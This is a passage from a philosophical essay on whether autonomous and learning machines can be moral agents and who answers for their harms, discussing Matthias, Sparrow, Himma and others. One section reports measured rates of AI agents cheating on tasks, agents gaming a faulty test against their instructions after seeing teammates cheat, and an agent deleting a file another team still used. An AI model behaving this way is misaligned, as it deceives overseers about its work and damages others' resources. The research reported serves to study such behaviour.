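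"Operational morality" is easy to confuse with operational autonomy. A hammer with a non-slip grip has operational morality because its maker designed it with safety in mind, but it has no operational autonomy. The autopilot has both. If engineers enabled the medicine robot to weigh refusals, it would move beyond operational morality, but it might not be able to work unsupervised for any longer than before.

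Functional morality can also be very crude. Formosa and Ryan imagine a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, following the principle of maximising total happiness. They class the car as an "explicit ethical agent", the philosopher James Moor's term for a machine that represents ethical considerations and acts on them. A cash machine that pays out the correct amount is only an "implicit" ethical agent, because it behaves honestly without representing honesty. But the car cannot assess whether maximising happiness is the right principle, so it has some functional morality but no moral autonomy, however long it drives unattended.

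### An argument with two meanings of "autonomous"

Some of the appeal of robot moral agency may come from an argument like this:

1. Moral agents are autonomous.
2. This robot is autonomous.
3. Therefore, this robot meets a condition of moral agency.

The conclusion is modest, since a robot could meet one condition and fail all the others. The argument is also valid if "autonomous" means the same thing in both premises. But people usually accept the first premise because they are thinking of moral autonomy. They excuse small children and people with severe delusions, who cannot properly examine what they are doing or govern themselves by the result. They accept the second premise because nobody is steering the robot, which shows only that it has operational autonomy.

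Keeping to one meaning makes the argument valid but leaves one of its premises in doubt. If "autonomous" means operationally autonomous throughout, the second premise is true, but the recruit on the drill ground is a counterexample to the first. It seems right that the sergeant does not really control her, because she could refuse, but defending the premise this way relies on her moral autonomy and so brings back the other meaning. If "autonomous" means morally autonomous throughout, the first premise is plausible, but the second still requires showing that the robot can examine and revise its ends.

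Sullins largely avoids the mistake by stating that he means the engineer's sense. Lin and colleagues are less consistent. They set aside free will and moral responsibility when they define autonomy, but in a footnote they describe a spectrum that runs from bacteria, through children, some animals and some robots, to "fully-autonomous, moral agents". Their definition concerns operational autonomy, which would put bacteria above children, because bacteria need much less supervision.

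Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) trace such confusions to the habit of describing technical functions in human terms. They warn against mixing an empirical sense of "autonomy", used to state facts about machines, with a normative sense that belongs to human life. Mixing the two explains part of the confusion, since calling a patient autonomous often means that doctors ought to respect her decisions, and nobody means that by "autonomous vehicle". But whether a smoker can reflect on her craving and change it is also a question of fact, so someone could keep facts and values strictly apart and still mistake running unsupervised for self-government.

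### Differences of degree, and doubts about humans

A defender of the argument can deny that "autonomy" changes its meaning. Perhaps operational and moral autonomy are the lower and upper parts of one scale, and the robot has less autonomy than adult humans. Children, after all, acquire moral autonomy gradually.

In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) noticed that AI researchers had two conflicting intuitions about autonomy. One was that a creature is less autonomous the more its surroundings determine its behaviour, like an ant whose winding path reflects the obstacles on the ground. The other was that a robot following an internal plan written by someone else is less autonomous than a creature that responds directly to its surroundings. Boden reconciled them by treating autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how far inner mechanisms shaped by the creature's own history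 affect its responses, how far it generated those mechanisms itself, and how far it can reflect on them or selectively modify them.

Machines of Boden's time already differed along these dimensions. She describes simulated insect-like robots whose control networks changed over many generations of artificial evolution. When a task did not require both eyes and whiskers, a robot's network might lose its connections to the whiskers, and the eyes might take over the spare units. The experimenters had not planned this change, so the resulting mechanism was to some extent self-generated. But the robot did not consider whether it would be better off without whiskers.

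Boden is right that autonomy comes in degrees, but the argument still fails on her account. A machine can gain a lot of autonomy on one of her dimensions without gaining any on another. The courier firm's delivery robot has habits that depend on its own history and that nobody programmed, so it has some autonomy on the first two dimensions. But it cannot reflect on those habits in the light of wider concerns, such as the safety of people coming round the corner. More weeks on the street would give it more habits but would not by themselves give it that ability, so they would not bring it closer to moral autonomy as growing up does for a child.

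Another reply is that humans also lack the stronger kind of autonomy. If everything a person does has earlier causes for which she is not responsible, her choices may be no freer than a robot's, and it would be unfair to hold the robot to a higher standard. Hakli and Mäkelä begin by leaving open the possibility that robots are responsible while humans are not.

This reply is strong against anyone who thinks that moral autonomy requires uncaused choices. But if it succeeds, the natural conclusion is that neither humans nor robots are moral agents in the traditional sense, which does not support the case for robot moral agency. The reply is much weaker against Dworkin's version. The mercenary's change of heart surely had causes, including the killing he had seen, but he still reflected on his values and changed them. Many humans plainly have that capacity, even if they seldom use it, and it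 would be fair to judge the robot by whether it has that capacity too.

### Free choice and moral understanding

Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, set out what he took to be the generally accepted conditions. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Anything that met both conditions would be a moral agent, whatever it was made of.

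Free choice requires, at the very least, that the agent be the direct cause of its own behaviour. Himma gives the example of a person who is injected by someone else with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger, and who therefore does not freely choose what he does in his rage. The example suggests that the condition requires more than its wording states. The drugged man does cause his own behaviour in an ordinary sense, since the anger is inside him and nobody is moving his limbs, but he cannot resist the anger. Similarly, the immediate cause of an operationally autonomous robot's movement is inside the robot, but that does not show that the robot could have held back.

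Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into several abilities. The agent must adequately grasp concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must understand basic principles, such as that one should not intentionally hurt people who don't deserve it. It must recognise which facts make a principle relevant, as when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head. And it must apply the principle correctly to clear cases. The delivery robot has none of these abilities. MedEthEx might seem to have a narrow version of some of them because it relates medical cases to ethical duties, but it does not act on its conclusions.

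Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both conditions require consciousness. His main reason is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. This is a good reason not to punish a machine without feelings, but it is less clear that it bears on whether the machine can understand a moral principle or do wrong. Floridi and Sanders, who separate accountability from responsibility, would deny that it does. Himma can reply that by "moral agent" he means something answerable for its conduct, in which case the disagreement is partly about what the term means.

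### Goals of one's own

Haselager's paper on robotics and the problems of autonomy (2005) looks for a sense of autonomy between the engineer's and the philosopher's. *Autonomy* (2007), a post on a blog about institutional robotics, summarises his argument. Robots fail the philosopher's test because programmers and designers supply their goals. But a system might have goals of its own without having chosen them, as long as those goals matter to its own success or failure. People do not choose to need food, for example, but getting it is still their own goal.

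Haselager's criterion is homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions within the limits needed to continue functioning. A robot owns a goal when the goal arises from a continuing attempt by its body and control system together to maintain that balance. A robot that regulates its energy level therefore has, in some way, a goal of its own, even though it is not free to ignore that goal. Haselager thinks that evolving a robot's behaviour instead of designing it increases the robot's autonomy, and that evolving the body along with the control system would increase it further.

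A mobile phone also regulates its energy, dimming its screen and shutting down some functions when its battery runs low, yet few people would say that it wants to stay on. Haselager could answer that a programmer added this behaviour and that it does not arise from the phone's body, but the same may be true of many robots that return to their chargers. A robot with a flat battery also usually works again once someone plugs it in, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. The summary mentions autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own parts, as a possible addition to homeostasis. Autopoiesis would bring a machine closer to having something at stake, but it would not give the machine moral autonomy, since a bacterium maintains and rebuilds itself without examining any of its ends.

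Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that a machine's goals always depend on human ones. She allows that AI systems can act without human intervention, pursue goals in changing conditions and even set some goals for themselves. But the goals they set are sub-goals that serve their designers' aims. Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn warning signs that nobody listed for it and decide to recommend a helpline. If the evidence is unclear, it might overestimate the risk of self-harm. We can explain why that makes sense only by referring to the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help.

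Popa extends the argument to artificial organisms that could reproduce. An animal's behaviour serves its own survival and reproduction, but scientists might build reproducing organisms only because this would be cheaper than making each generation from scratch. The offspring would then exist for the sake of the research project. She is willing to grant some AI systems a minimal kind of agency, which distinguishes them from hammers, but not moral agency.

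Popa and Haselager disagree less than they seem to. Popa distinguishes behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system acts in relation to its environment and programming, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it maintains itself, and she discusses only the behavioural kind. Haselager bases ownership of goals on self-maintenance, so he could accept that the designers' purposes explain why a robot exists and still hold that some of its goals are its own. Similarly, a couple might have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, but the child's hunger is her own from the beginning, and her later ambitions may have nothing to do with farming.

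The parallel suggests a test for Popa's claim about sub-goals. The delivery robot cuts corners because this saves time, which the firm wants, so the habit fits her description well. Suppose the firm rearranged the routes so that cutting corners took longer, and the robot kept cutting them despite every opportunity to learn that it did. The firm's goal would explain how the habit began but not why it continued. The robot might simply be malfunctioning, so the case would not prove that it had acquired a goal of its own. But it would show that human goals do not always fully explain what a robot does.

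### Two scales for current AI

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, place autonomy on a spectrum from basic machine autonomy to the full autonomous agency of some mature humans. A vehicle that finds its own route is at the lower end. They grade the higher kind by whether an agent can generate and prioritise its own goals, has a genuine choice, and can critically reflect on its values and change them. To illustrate a lack of genuine choice, they use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His options are too limited for him to direct his own life. A robot that can choose only between two routes to the same address might be in a similar position.

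Formosa and colleagues judge that the AI systems of early 2025 were close to the lower end, because training and data had imposed values that the systems could not critically revise. They compare such systems to people who grew up under strong oppression. The comparison is helpful but does not entirely support their verdict, since people with oppressive upbringings are usually still moral agents, and some, like the mercenary, come to reject what they were taught. Being unable to revise imposed values therefore weakens a machine's claim to moral agency more than having had them imposed. Unlike Himma, Formosa and colleagues leave open that a future machine without consciousness could be a limited kind of moral agent.

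The European technology policy think tank interface classifies AI agents by operational autonomy only. At the two lowest levels, an agent performs narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and legal liability remains largely with the user. At the next two, responsibility begins to shift to the developers and to the companies that integrate the agent into their products. At the fifth level, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and developers and providers bear more of the liability because the user has less control. Liability stays with people or companies at every level and never passes to the agent.

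## Learning machines whose makers cannot predict them

Under schemes like interface's, a person or a company always answers for the harm an AI agent does. Matthias argued in 2004 that such arrangements become unjust once machines learn. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for something only if they have control over it.
2. They have control over a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it.
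3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour.
4. Therefore, nobody can justly hold them responsible for it.

The first premise draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Matthias explains it, people are responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it, decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from. Being responsible means either owing others an explanation of one's intentions and beliefs, or being a fitting target of reactions such as resentment and praise. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.

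Matthias leaves the second premise mostly implicit. It comes from his idea that an operating manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. The premise is too strong as a general claim about control. A rider cannot predict when her horse will shy, but she can usually keep it on the path. Similarly, the maker of a lift that learns could add a fixed rule that any call unanswered for three minutes goes to the front of the queue. That would prevent very long waits without anyone having to predict the lift's journeys. Matthias could reply that such rules only guard against harms that somebody has thought of, and nobody thought of the delivery robot's habit of cutting corners.

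### What the programmer loses with each method

Most of the paper defends the third premise by examining what the programmer no longer controls under each method of AI programming.

In a procedural language such as C, the programmer writes every instruction. She can inspect the program at any time, explain it to a colleague and correct a faulty line, so Matthias says the errors are always hers. This is a little idealised, because large teams write programs that no single member fully understands, but someone can usually trace an error to a line that a person wrote.

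Symbolic systems contain facts and rules that people can read. An expert system for diagnosing car faults might have a rule that dim headlights and a silent starter motor indicate a flat battery. The programmer may write all the rules, but other software searches through them for a conclusion, in an order she may not know, so she loses control over the order of events. Matthias does not think this is a serious loss, since she can still check and correct the rules.

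A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The programmer cannot read from these numbers what the network has learned or, more importantly for Matthias, what it has not. He thought that people could find out what a network had learned only by testing it, as they do with animals and other people. That is no longer quite true. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector on a language model's internal activity to recognise when someone had told the model that it could cheat on a test. But such a detector finds only what researchers have decided to look for, so it does not solve the problem of seeing what a network has not learned.

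In reinforcement learning, a machine tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, often while it is already in use. Matthias imagines a ninety-floor tower with sixteen lifts and a week-long conference on the 34th floor. The lifts should learn to wait at that floor, and to stop waiting there when the conference ends. The programmer no longer has a finished product to test, because the machine keeps changing after the tests. She must also allow it to make errors, since it cannot learn without them.

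Genetic algorithms imitate evolution. To find a way through a maze, a computer might start with many random strings of the words "left" and "right", discard those that lead into walls, and combine the more successful ones into new strings. The programmer does not write the solution, but she still chooses the words and what they mean. In genetic programming, the computer evolves programs, and the programmer no longer chooses the words or their meanings.

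Finally, mobile agents such as spacecraft, robot pets and programs that index the internet act out of their maker's sight, so she may not learn of a fault until it is too late to intervene. Matthias writes that by this stage the programmer has changed from a coder into a "creator of software organisms".

The list describes well how programmers' work has changed, but several of these losses have little to do with prediction. A neural network with fixed weights and no added randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so its maker can find out what it would do in a given situation by testing it, even though she cannot interpret the weights. A spacecraft may follow a timetable to the second even when it is millions of kilometres away. Learning during use makes prediction hardest, because it changes the machine after its maker has tested it.

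### The rover, the lift and the cancer test

Matthias changes his story of the Mars vehicle so that the vehicle learns. It photographs each stretch of ground it crosses and stores the picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was. When it sees similar ground, it uses the estimate to decide whether to go around it. One day it drives into a hole, and no command from the operator caused this. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the vehicle acted partly on experience it had gathered on Mars.

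As part of the defence, the programmer claims that similar kinds of ground will surely look similar in a picture. This assumption is reasonable, but it is the programmer's own, and it does not guarantee that ground that looks similar is equally safe. Dust could make a hole look like level sand. The programmer could not have known about this hole, but could have known that misleading appearances would endanger the vehicle.

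In a similar case, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, at considerable cost. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be able to prove mathematically that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but he says the manufacturer could not have predicted or averted this particular wait and so is not responsible for it.

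Such waits are less surprising than he suggests, because the system is designed to minimise overall waiting time. Suppose that a thousand people use the lifts in a day and wait thirty seconds on average. If one of them waits half an hour, the average rises by less than two seconds. A system trained only on the average is therefore barely penalised for such a wait, and an engineer could have worked that out before installing it. Similarly, nobody could have predicted which child the galloping AIBO would injure, but if a robot learns to save its battery and its training does not penalise collisions, we should expect it to learn some dangerous ways of walking.

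Matthias also describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A false alarm can cause a patient great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm if people clearly knew the system's limitations beforehand, because the programmer correctly chose the less dangerous kind of error.

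That seems right, but it is a different kind of excuse. The rover's programmer was supposedly innocent because of something they could not foresee. The cancer test's programmer foresaw the false alarms and decided they were worth accepting. That is a justification for taking a risk, and it depends on having some control over how often each kind of error occurs.

### Single occasions and rates

Predicting what a machine will do on one occasion (instance prediction) is different from predicting how often it will do a certain kind of thing (rate prediction). Fire insurers, for example, know roughly how many houses will burn down next year, though they cannot say which ones. Matthias's third premise is plausible if it concerns instance prediction but often false if it concerns rate prediction.

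Matthias anticipates this point in a footnote. He grants that makers can predict their machines statistically. They might predict, for example, that 97% of lifts will operate within 1% of their best performance. But he says that such a prediction does not rule out errors, so it is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility.

This dismissal is too quick, because responsibility rarely requires certainty about the outcome. A man who fires a gun into the air over a crowded square does not know whether the bullet will hit anyone, but people would blame him for an injury because he knew enough about the risk. A known error rate is at least relevant to whether someone acted reasonably, and Matthias himself relies on one when he excuses the programmer of the cancer test.

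In another footnote, he accepts that the manufacturer of the lift might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly describe the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

Matthias is right that selling a lift and making someone wait are different things to be responsible for. Two firms might sell identical robots with equal care, and only one of the robots might ever hurt anyone. But he concedes a lot in the footnote. If the manual doesn't mention the danger, the manufacturer can be responsible. If it does, the buyer knowingly accepted an occasional long wait, and by Matthias's own account of manuals, responsibility passes to the operator. No one is to blame only when everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, and Matthias agrees that societies have long treated such cases as accidents. His remark about safer systems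 doesn't remove responsibility either. A surgeon who attempts a risky operation because nothing else would help has a good reason, but she still owes the family an explanation.

### How many examples are enough

In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) examined whether people can predict how often a machine will make mistakes without knowing what it has learned. They used a branch of mathematics called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which deals with how many examples a learner needs before its mistakes are very likely to be rare.

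Suppose the courier firm wants its robot to learn when to slow down at a corner. The robot can detect twenty features, such as darkness or a nearby shop door. Its rule will be a list of some of these features, and it will slow down whenever at least one feature on the list is present. Each feature is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^20 possible lists, or about a million. A supervisor shows the robot randomly chosen corners from its routes and gives the right answer for each. The robot then adopts any list that fits all the examples.

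*Computational Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives a standard result for learners of this kind:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of possible rules, and ε is the largest acceptable error rate. δ is the largest acceptable chance that an unlucky choice of examples will let through a rule with an error rate above ε. For the firm, ln|H| is about 13.86. If it sets both ε and δ at 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. The sum of the two logarithms divided by ε is about 1,847, so roughly 1,850 corners are enough.

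UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1* includes a short proof. A bad list is one that gives the wrong answer at more than 1% of corners. The chance that it is right about a random corner is less than 0.99, so the chance that it is right about 1,847 random corners in a row is less than 0.99 to the power of 1,847, or about one in 115 million. There are at most about a million bad lists, so the chance that even one of them fits all the examples is below 1%.

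The firm can work this out before training begins. It can be 99% confident that the robot will be wrong at no more than about one corner in a hundred, even though it does not know which list the robot will adopt or which corners it will get wrong. A maker can therefore know roughly how often a machine will fail without knowing what the machine has learned.

The calculation assumes that at least one of the lists is right about every corner. Without that assumption, a formula in the slides from UW-Madison requires about 92,000 examples, and it only limits the robot's true error rate to one percentage point above its rate on those examples. A large neural network has so many possible rules that such formulas are of little use. But the maker can stop the training and test the finished network on new examples. By a related formula, however the network works internally, about 23,000 new examples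 are enough to be 99% confident that its true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate.

Marino and Tamburrini stress what such results leave out. They point out, among other things, that no efficient method can reliably learn some simple kinds of rule. An example would be slowing down if it is both dark and wet, or if there is both a door and a blind corner. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty is the computing time needed to find a rule that fits the examples. If the robot finds one, the guarantee still applies.

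Their point about the seriousness of errors is better. The formula counts every mistake equally, so the robot's mistakes might all be needless slowing or all be collisions. A maker who knows only the overall error rate does not know how much harm to expect, and would have to measure the dangerous errors separately, as the designers of the cancer test did.

### When conditions change

The guarantee covers only corners drawn from the same source as the training examples. The slides define the error rate as the chance of a mistake on an example drawn at random from one fixed distribution, here the mix of corners on the robot's routes. If that mix changes, the error rate can change even if the robot stays the same.

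Suppose the robot has learned a list that fails only outside schools at the end of the day, and such corners make up 0.5% of those on its routes. Its error rate is 0.5%, well within the limit. The firm then wins a contract to deliver to schools, and these corners become 40% of the total. The robot's error rate rises to 40%, though it still follows the same list. The 1,850 examples don't protect the firm against this, because hardly any came from corners outside schools.

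Testing cannot remove the problem completely. Marino and Tamburrini point out that makers have to assume their examples are representative, and that this assumption is as hard to justify as any other inference from past to future cases. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, argue that learning robots depend on background hypotheses that are always conjectural, which limits how well people can predict and control the robots.

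This alone does not help Matthias's argument much. Bridge engineers also assume that future loads and winds will resemble past ones, and they can still be responsible when a bridge collapses. His argument is stronger when a robot keeps learning in use. The result about 1,850 corners applies to a rule that stays fixed once the robot has adopted it, but the delivery robot's rule kept changing for weeks.

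Rates measured in current AI agents are useful but can easily mislead. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of twenty models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

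Nobody can tell from these figures whether an agent will delete a particular file on a particular afternoon, but the difference between rates of 0.8% and 62.8% matters to a company choosing between models. Individual cases also become easier to predict as rates approach 0% or 100%. If an agent cheats on a certain kind of task nearly every time, it will probably cheat on the next one.

Vaid's experiments show that a cheating rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. He gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% did, although the model's weights had not changed. Agents also cheated without a teammate's example when a single sentence told them that the system would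 accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that worked alone and received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not receive it and could not see teammates' work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

A developer who had tested these agents only in isolation would have badly mispredicted how they behave in teams. To that extent, Matthias is right that makers can become unable to predict what their machines will do in the world. But what makers can predict depends partly on which tests someone has run. Vaid discovered the higher rate by testing the agents in teams, and developers who know of his results can now expect it.

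### Liability without blame

Marino and Tamburrini accept that makers often cannot predict what their robots will do, but they deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. They think Matthias applies the requirement of control too broadly. Moral blame may require control, but the law has long assigned liability where nobody is clearly to blame or the chain of causes is unclear.

Their examples include parents, pet owners and the owners of factories whose workers cause damage. They also cite the old legal maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, meaning that whoever enjoys the advantages of something should bear its disadvantages. A manufacturer that expects to profit from its products can therefore owe compensation for the harm they do. On this approach, a society has to decide which kinds of damage to tolerate and how to share the cost of compensation. Marino and Tamburrini want scientists to help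 write the rules by assessing risks, but they also want to involve wider groups, since the rules depend on who benefits from the robots.

Their example of parents is weaker than the others, because they describe parents as liable for failing to educate or supervise a child properly, which is a kind of fault. The manufacturer is a better example because it can owe compensation without having been careless. The woman with the broken wrist could then claim her medical costs from the robot's manufacturer without proving that anyone had foreseen the robot's habit.

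This is a good answer to Matthias's claim that makers cannot justly be liable, but it leaves open whether anyone wronged the woman. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, but their argument shows only that there need be no gap in compensation. They might reply that a gap in moral responsibility is nothing new, since people have always suffered injuries for which nobody deserved blame.

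### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for other robots the enemy has destroyed, and not because of a malfunction or a mistake about the target. Sparrow considers three possible culprits and rejects them all.

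The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. And if the weapon learns from experience, it will eventually make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer is a more natural choice. When an officer orders long-range artillery to fire, she accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible if they do. Sparrow concedes that if an autonomous weapon is merely unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. But he denies that autonomy is just unpredictability, because people expect "smart" weapons to be more reliable than ordinary ones. In his view, an autonomous weapon really chooses its targets, so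 the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. He argues that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame her for what it does.

The machine is the only remaining candidate for responsibility. Sparrow holds that something can be responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment must cause suffering. An army could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. People would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet these conditions. One that did would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of human soldiers would defeat the purpose of using robots.

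Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make too many decisions of their own for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers only partly supports his argument. Recruiting young children as soldiers is a war crime, and most people blame the recruiters for much of what the children do. A man who hires a killer also shares responsibility for the murder even though the killer freely chose to commit it, which counts against Sparrow's claim that no one else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. Sparrow might say that the man is responsible only for hiring the killer, but then an officer could likewise be responsible for sending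 out the weapon.

Sparrow and Matthias both conclude that there can be harm for which nobody is responsible, but they disagree about ordinary learning machines. Matthias requires only that the maker and operator could not predict what happened, while Sparrow also requires that the machine was acting on ends of its own. Sparrow would probably treat the delivery robot like artillery and hold the firm responsible for sending it out.

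### From a responsibility gap to a guilty machine

Matthias says in the 2004 paper that people must attribute the errors of learning machines to the machines themselves and not to their designers or operators. But he does not infer that a machine is responsible for a harm because no human is. He declines to discuss whether the machines are really intelligent, since he says the gap concerns the human side of the relationship, and he concludes that morality and law have to change. Sparrow rejects the inference outright, since he thinks the machine is not responsible either.

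Sullins writes that the programmers of an autonomous robot are "somewhat responsible but not entirely so", much as parents influence their children's moral decisions without being the only cause of those decisions. He infers that the programmers are not the only candidates for moral agency, which leaves open the possibility that the robot is a moral agent.

The word "possible" matters because Sullins does not claim that the programmers' partial innocence is enough, and he goes on to set three requirements. Even so, his comparison with parents relies on part of what he needs to show. People hold parents only partly responsible for their grown children because they already regard the children as moral agents. A person can be partly responsible for something without another agent being responsible for the rest. If someone leaves a rake beside a path and the wind blows it under a cyclist's wheel,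 that person is partly to blame for the accident, but nobody blames the wind for the rest.

Blame is not a fixed amount to be divided up. Two robbers can each be fully to blame for the same robbery, and an unforeseeable landslide may be nobody's fault. Showing that the programmer deserves little or no blame therefore does not show that the robot deserves any. It removes a rival explanation of the robot's behaviour, but a case for the robot's moral agency would still need evidence about the robot, such as whether it can understand that it has hurt someone.

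Suppose the delivery robot's programmer seems innocent because she apparently did not foresee its habit of cutting corners, and someone concludes that the robot itself did wrong. A colleague then finds an old email in which the programmer predicted the habit and decided to ignore it. She is now clearly to blame. If her innocence had been the reason for blaming the robot, the email would remove that reason, even though the robot's software and behavior would be the same.

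## Whether designers stay responsible for machines that learn

The old email would establish the programmer's guilt because it shows that she foresaw the robot's habit of cutting corners. Matthias would excuse programmers who could not have foreseen such behavior. Several writers disagree. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* that designers stay responsible even for a program that can rewrite every part of itself, which seems the hardest case for their view.

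### The user's view and the designer's view

Floridi and Sanders made a machine's agency depend on the observer's level of abstraction (LoA). Grodzinsky and colleagues reply using two such levels. At LoA1 the observer is a user, who sees what the machine does. At LoA2 the observer is the designer, who also sees the table that controls it. The table is in effect a list of what the machine does next in each situation it might be in. In principle, a designer could write out any robot's program as such a list, though it would usually be absurdly long.

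A machine and a person can look alike to a user. A neighbour who watches the delivery robot for several weeks might say the same things about it as about a human courier, such as that it slows down at corners and hurries when it is late. But somebody wrote the robot's table and can read it. A neuroscientist might one day read the courier's brain in similar detail, though she would not have written it.

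### Three kinds of table

Grodzinsky and colleagues distinguish unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables. The speed at which the delivery robot takes blind corners can illustrate all three.

| Row of the table | Unmodifiable | Modifiable | Fully modifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at a blind corner | 3 km/h | 3 km/h, later 5 | 3 km/h, later 9 |
| After a late delivery | No row | Add 0.5 km/h | Add 0.5 km/h, later 1 |
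| After a collision | No row | Subtract 1 km/h | Subtract 1 km/h, later 0 |
| Top speed | 6 km/h | 6 km/h | 6 km/h, later 10 |
| Every week | No row | No row | Change one row at random and keep the change if deliveries get faster |

With the unmodifiable table, the robot always takes blind corners at 3 km/h. The modifiable table has two extra rows that adjust this speed, so six late deliveries and one collision raise it from 3 to 5 km/h. But the robot cannot change those two rows or its top speed.

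Every row of the fully modifiable table can change. Suppose the robot's weekly experiments double the increase for lateness, remove the penalty for collisions and raise the top speed to 10 km/h. The same six late deliveries and one collision then bring the speed at blind corners to 9 km/h. Because the row that governs the experiments can also change, after a year the robot might be altering itself by a method that nobody wrote.

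Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, even if it looks like one to its users, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. This seems right. If the designer had typed in 9 km/h instead of 3, she could hardly blame the robot, though she could perhaps blame the firm for demanding speed.

The modifiable table already partly supports Matthias's argument. The designer cannot predict how fast the robot will take a particular corner next March, because that depends on how many deliveries are late before then. But she knows it will never exceed 6 km/h, because the robot cannot change the row that sets this limit. She can check in advance whether 6 km/h is safe at a blind corner, so she has no excuse if it isn't.

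### Why a self-rewriting program does not excuse its designer

The fully modifiable table removes that guarantee. Grodzinsky and colleagues imagine an agent with such a table that is capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*" and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. The asterisks mark machine counterparts of the human abilities, so a program can be said to have them without learning or meaning things as a person does. The delivery robot learns* to take corners quickly because its experience changes its table. It has intentionality* because its table directs its behaviour towards fast deliveries, though neither fact shows that it understands what a delivery is.

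They conclude that even for this agent the designer retains "strong moral responsibility", and the example suggests why. The robot could raise its own top speed only because the designer had put top speed among the rows it could change. The starting table also shows that the changes were likely to weaken the collision penalty, because the robot keeps whatever makes deliveries faster and the only row that discourages collisions slows it down. The designer could not have predicted the figure of 9 km/h or the week the robot would reach it, but she could have seen that the penalty would probably not last.

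Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility "tracing". A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but people blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly put alcohol in his orange juice, he would have made no such choice. Tracing also requires that the person could have foreseen the general kind of harm when making the earlier choice. A designer's earlier choice is to build and release a machine that can change in certain ways. She must have been able to foresee the kind of harm it might cause, but not the particular occasion.

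In *Behind the Mask*, the same three writers (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2012) later discussed robots that pass for human. They point out that the developer always knows such a robot is not human, whatever its users believe, and acts on those users through the robot. They add that a convincing disguise requires so much complexity that the developer may struggle to understand or control the robot, and may pay less attention to the morality of what it does. In that case, the developer lacks control partly because they gave priority to the disguise.

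They also consider automated phone calls that trick people into sending money. They treat the robot and its user as a single agent accountable for the calls, but assign moral responsibility to the person who chose to use the robot this way. They follow Floridi's distinction between accountability and responsibility but give it a more practical use, since their analysis always leads back to someone who made a decision.

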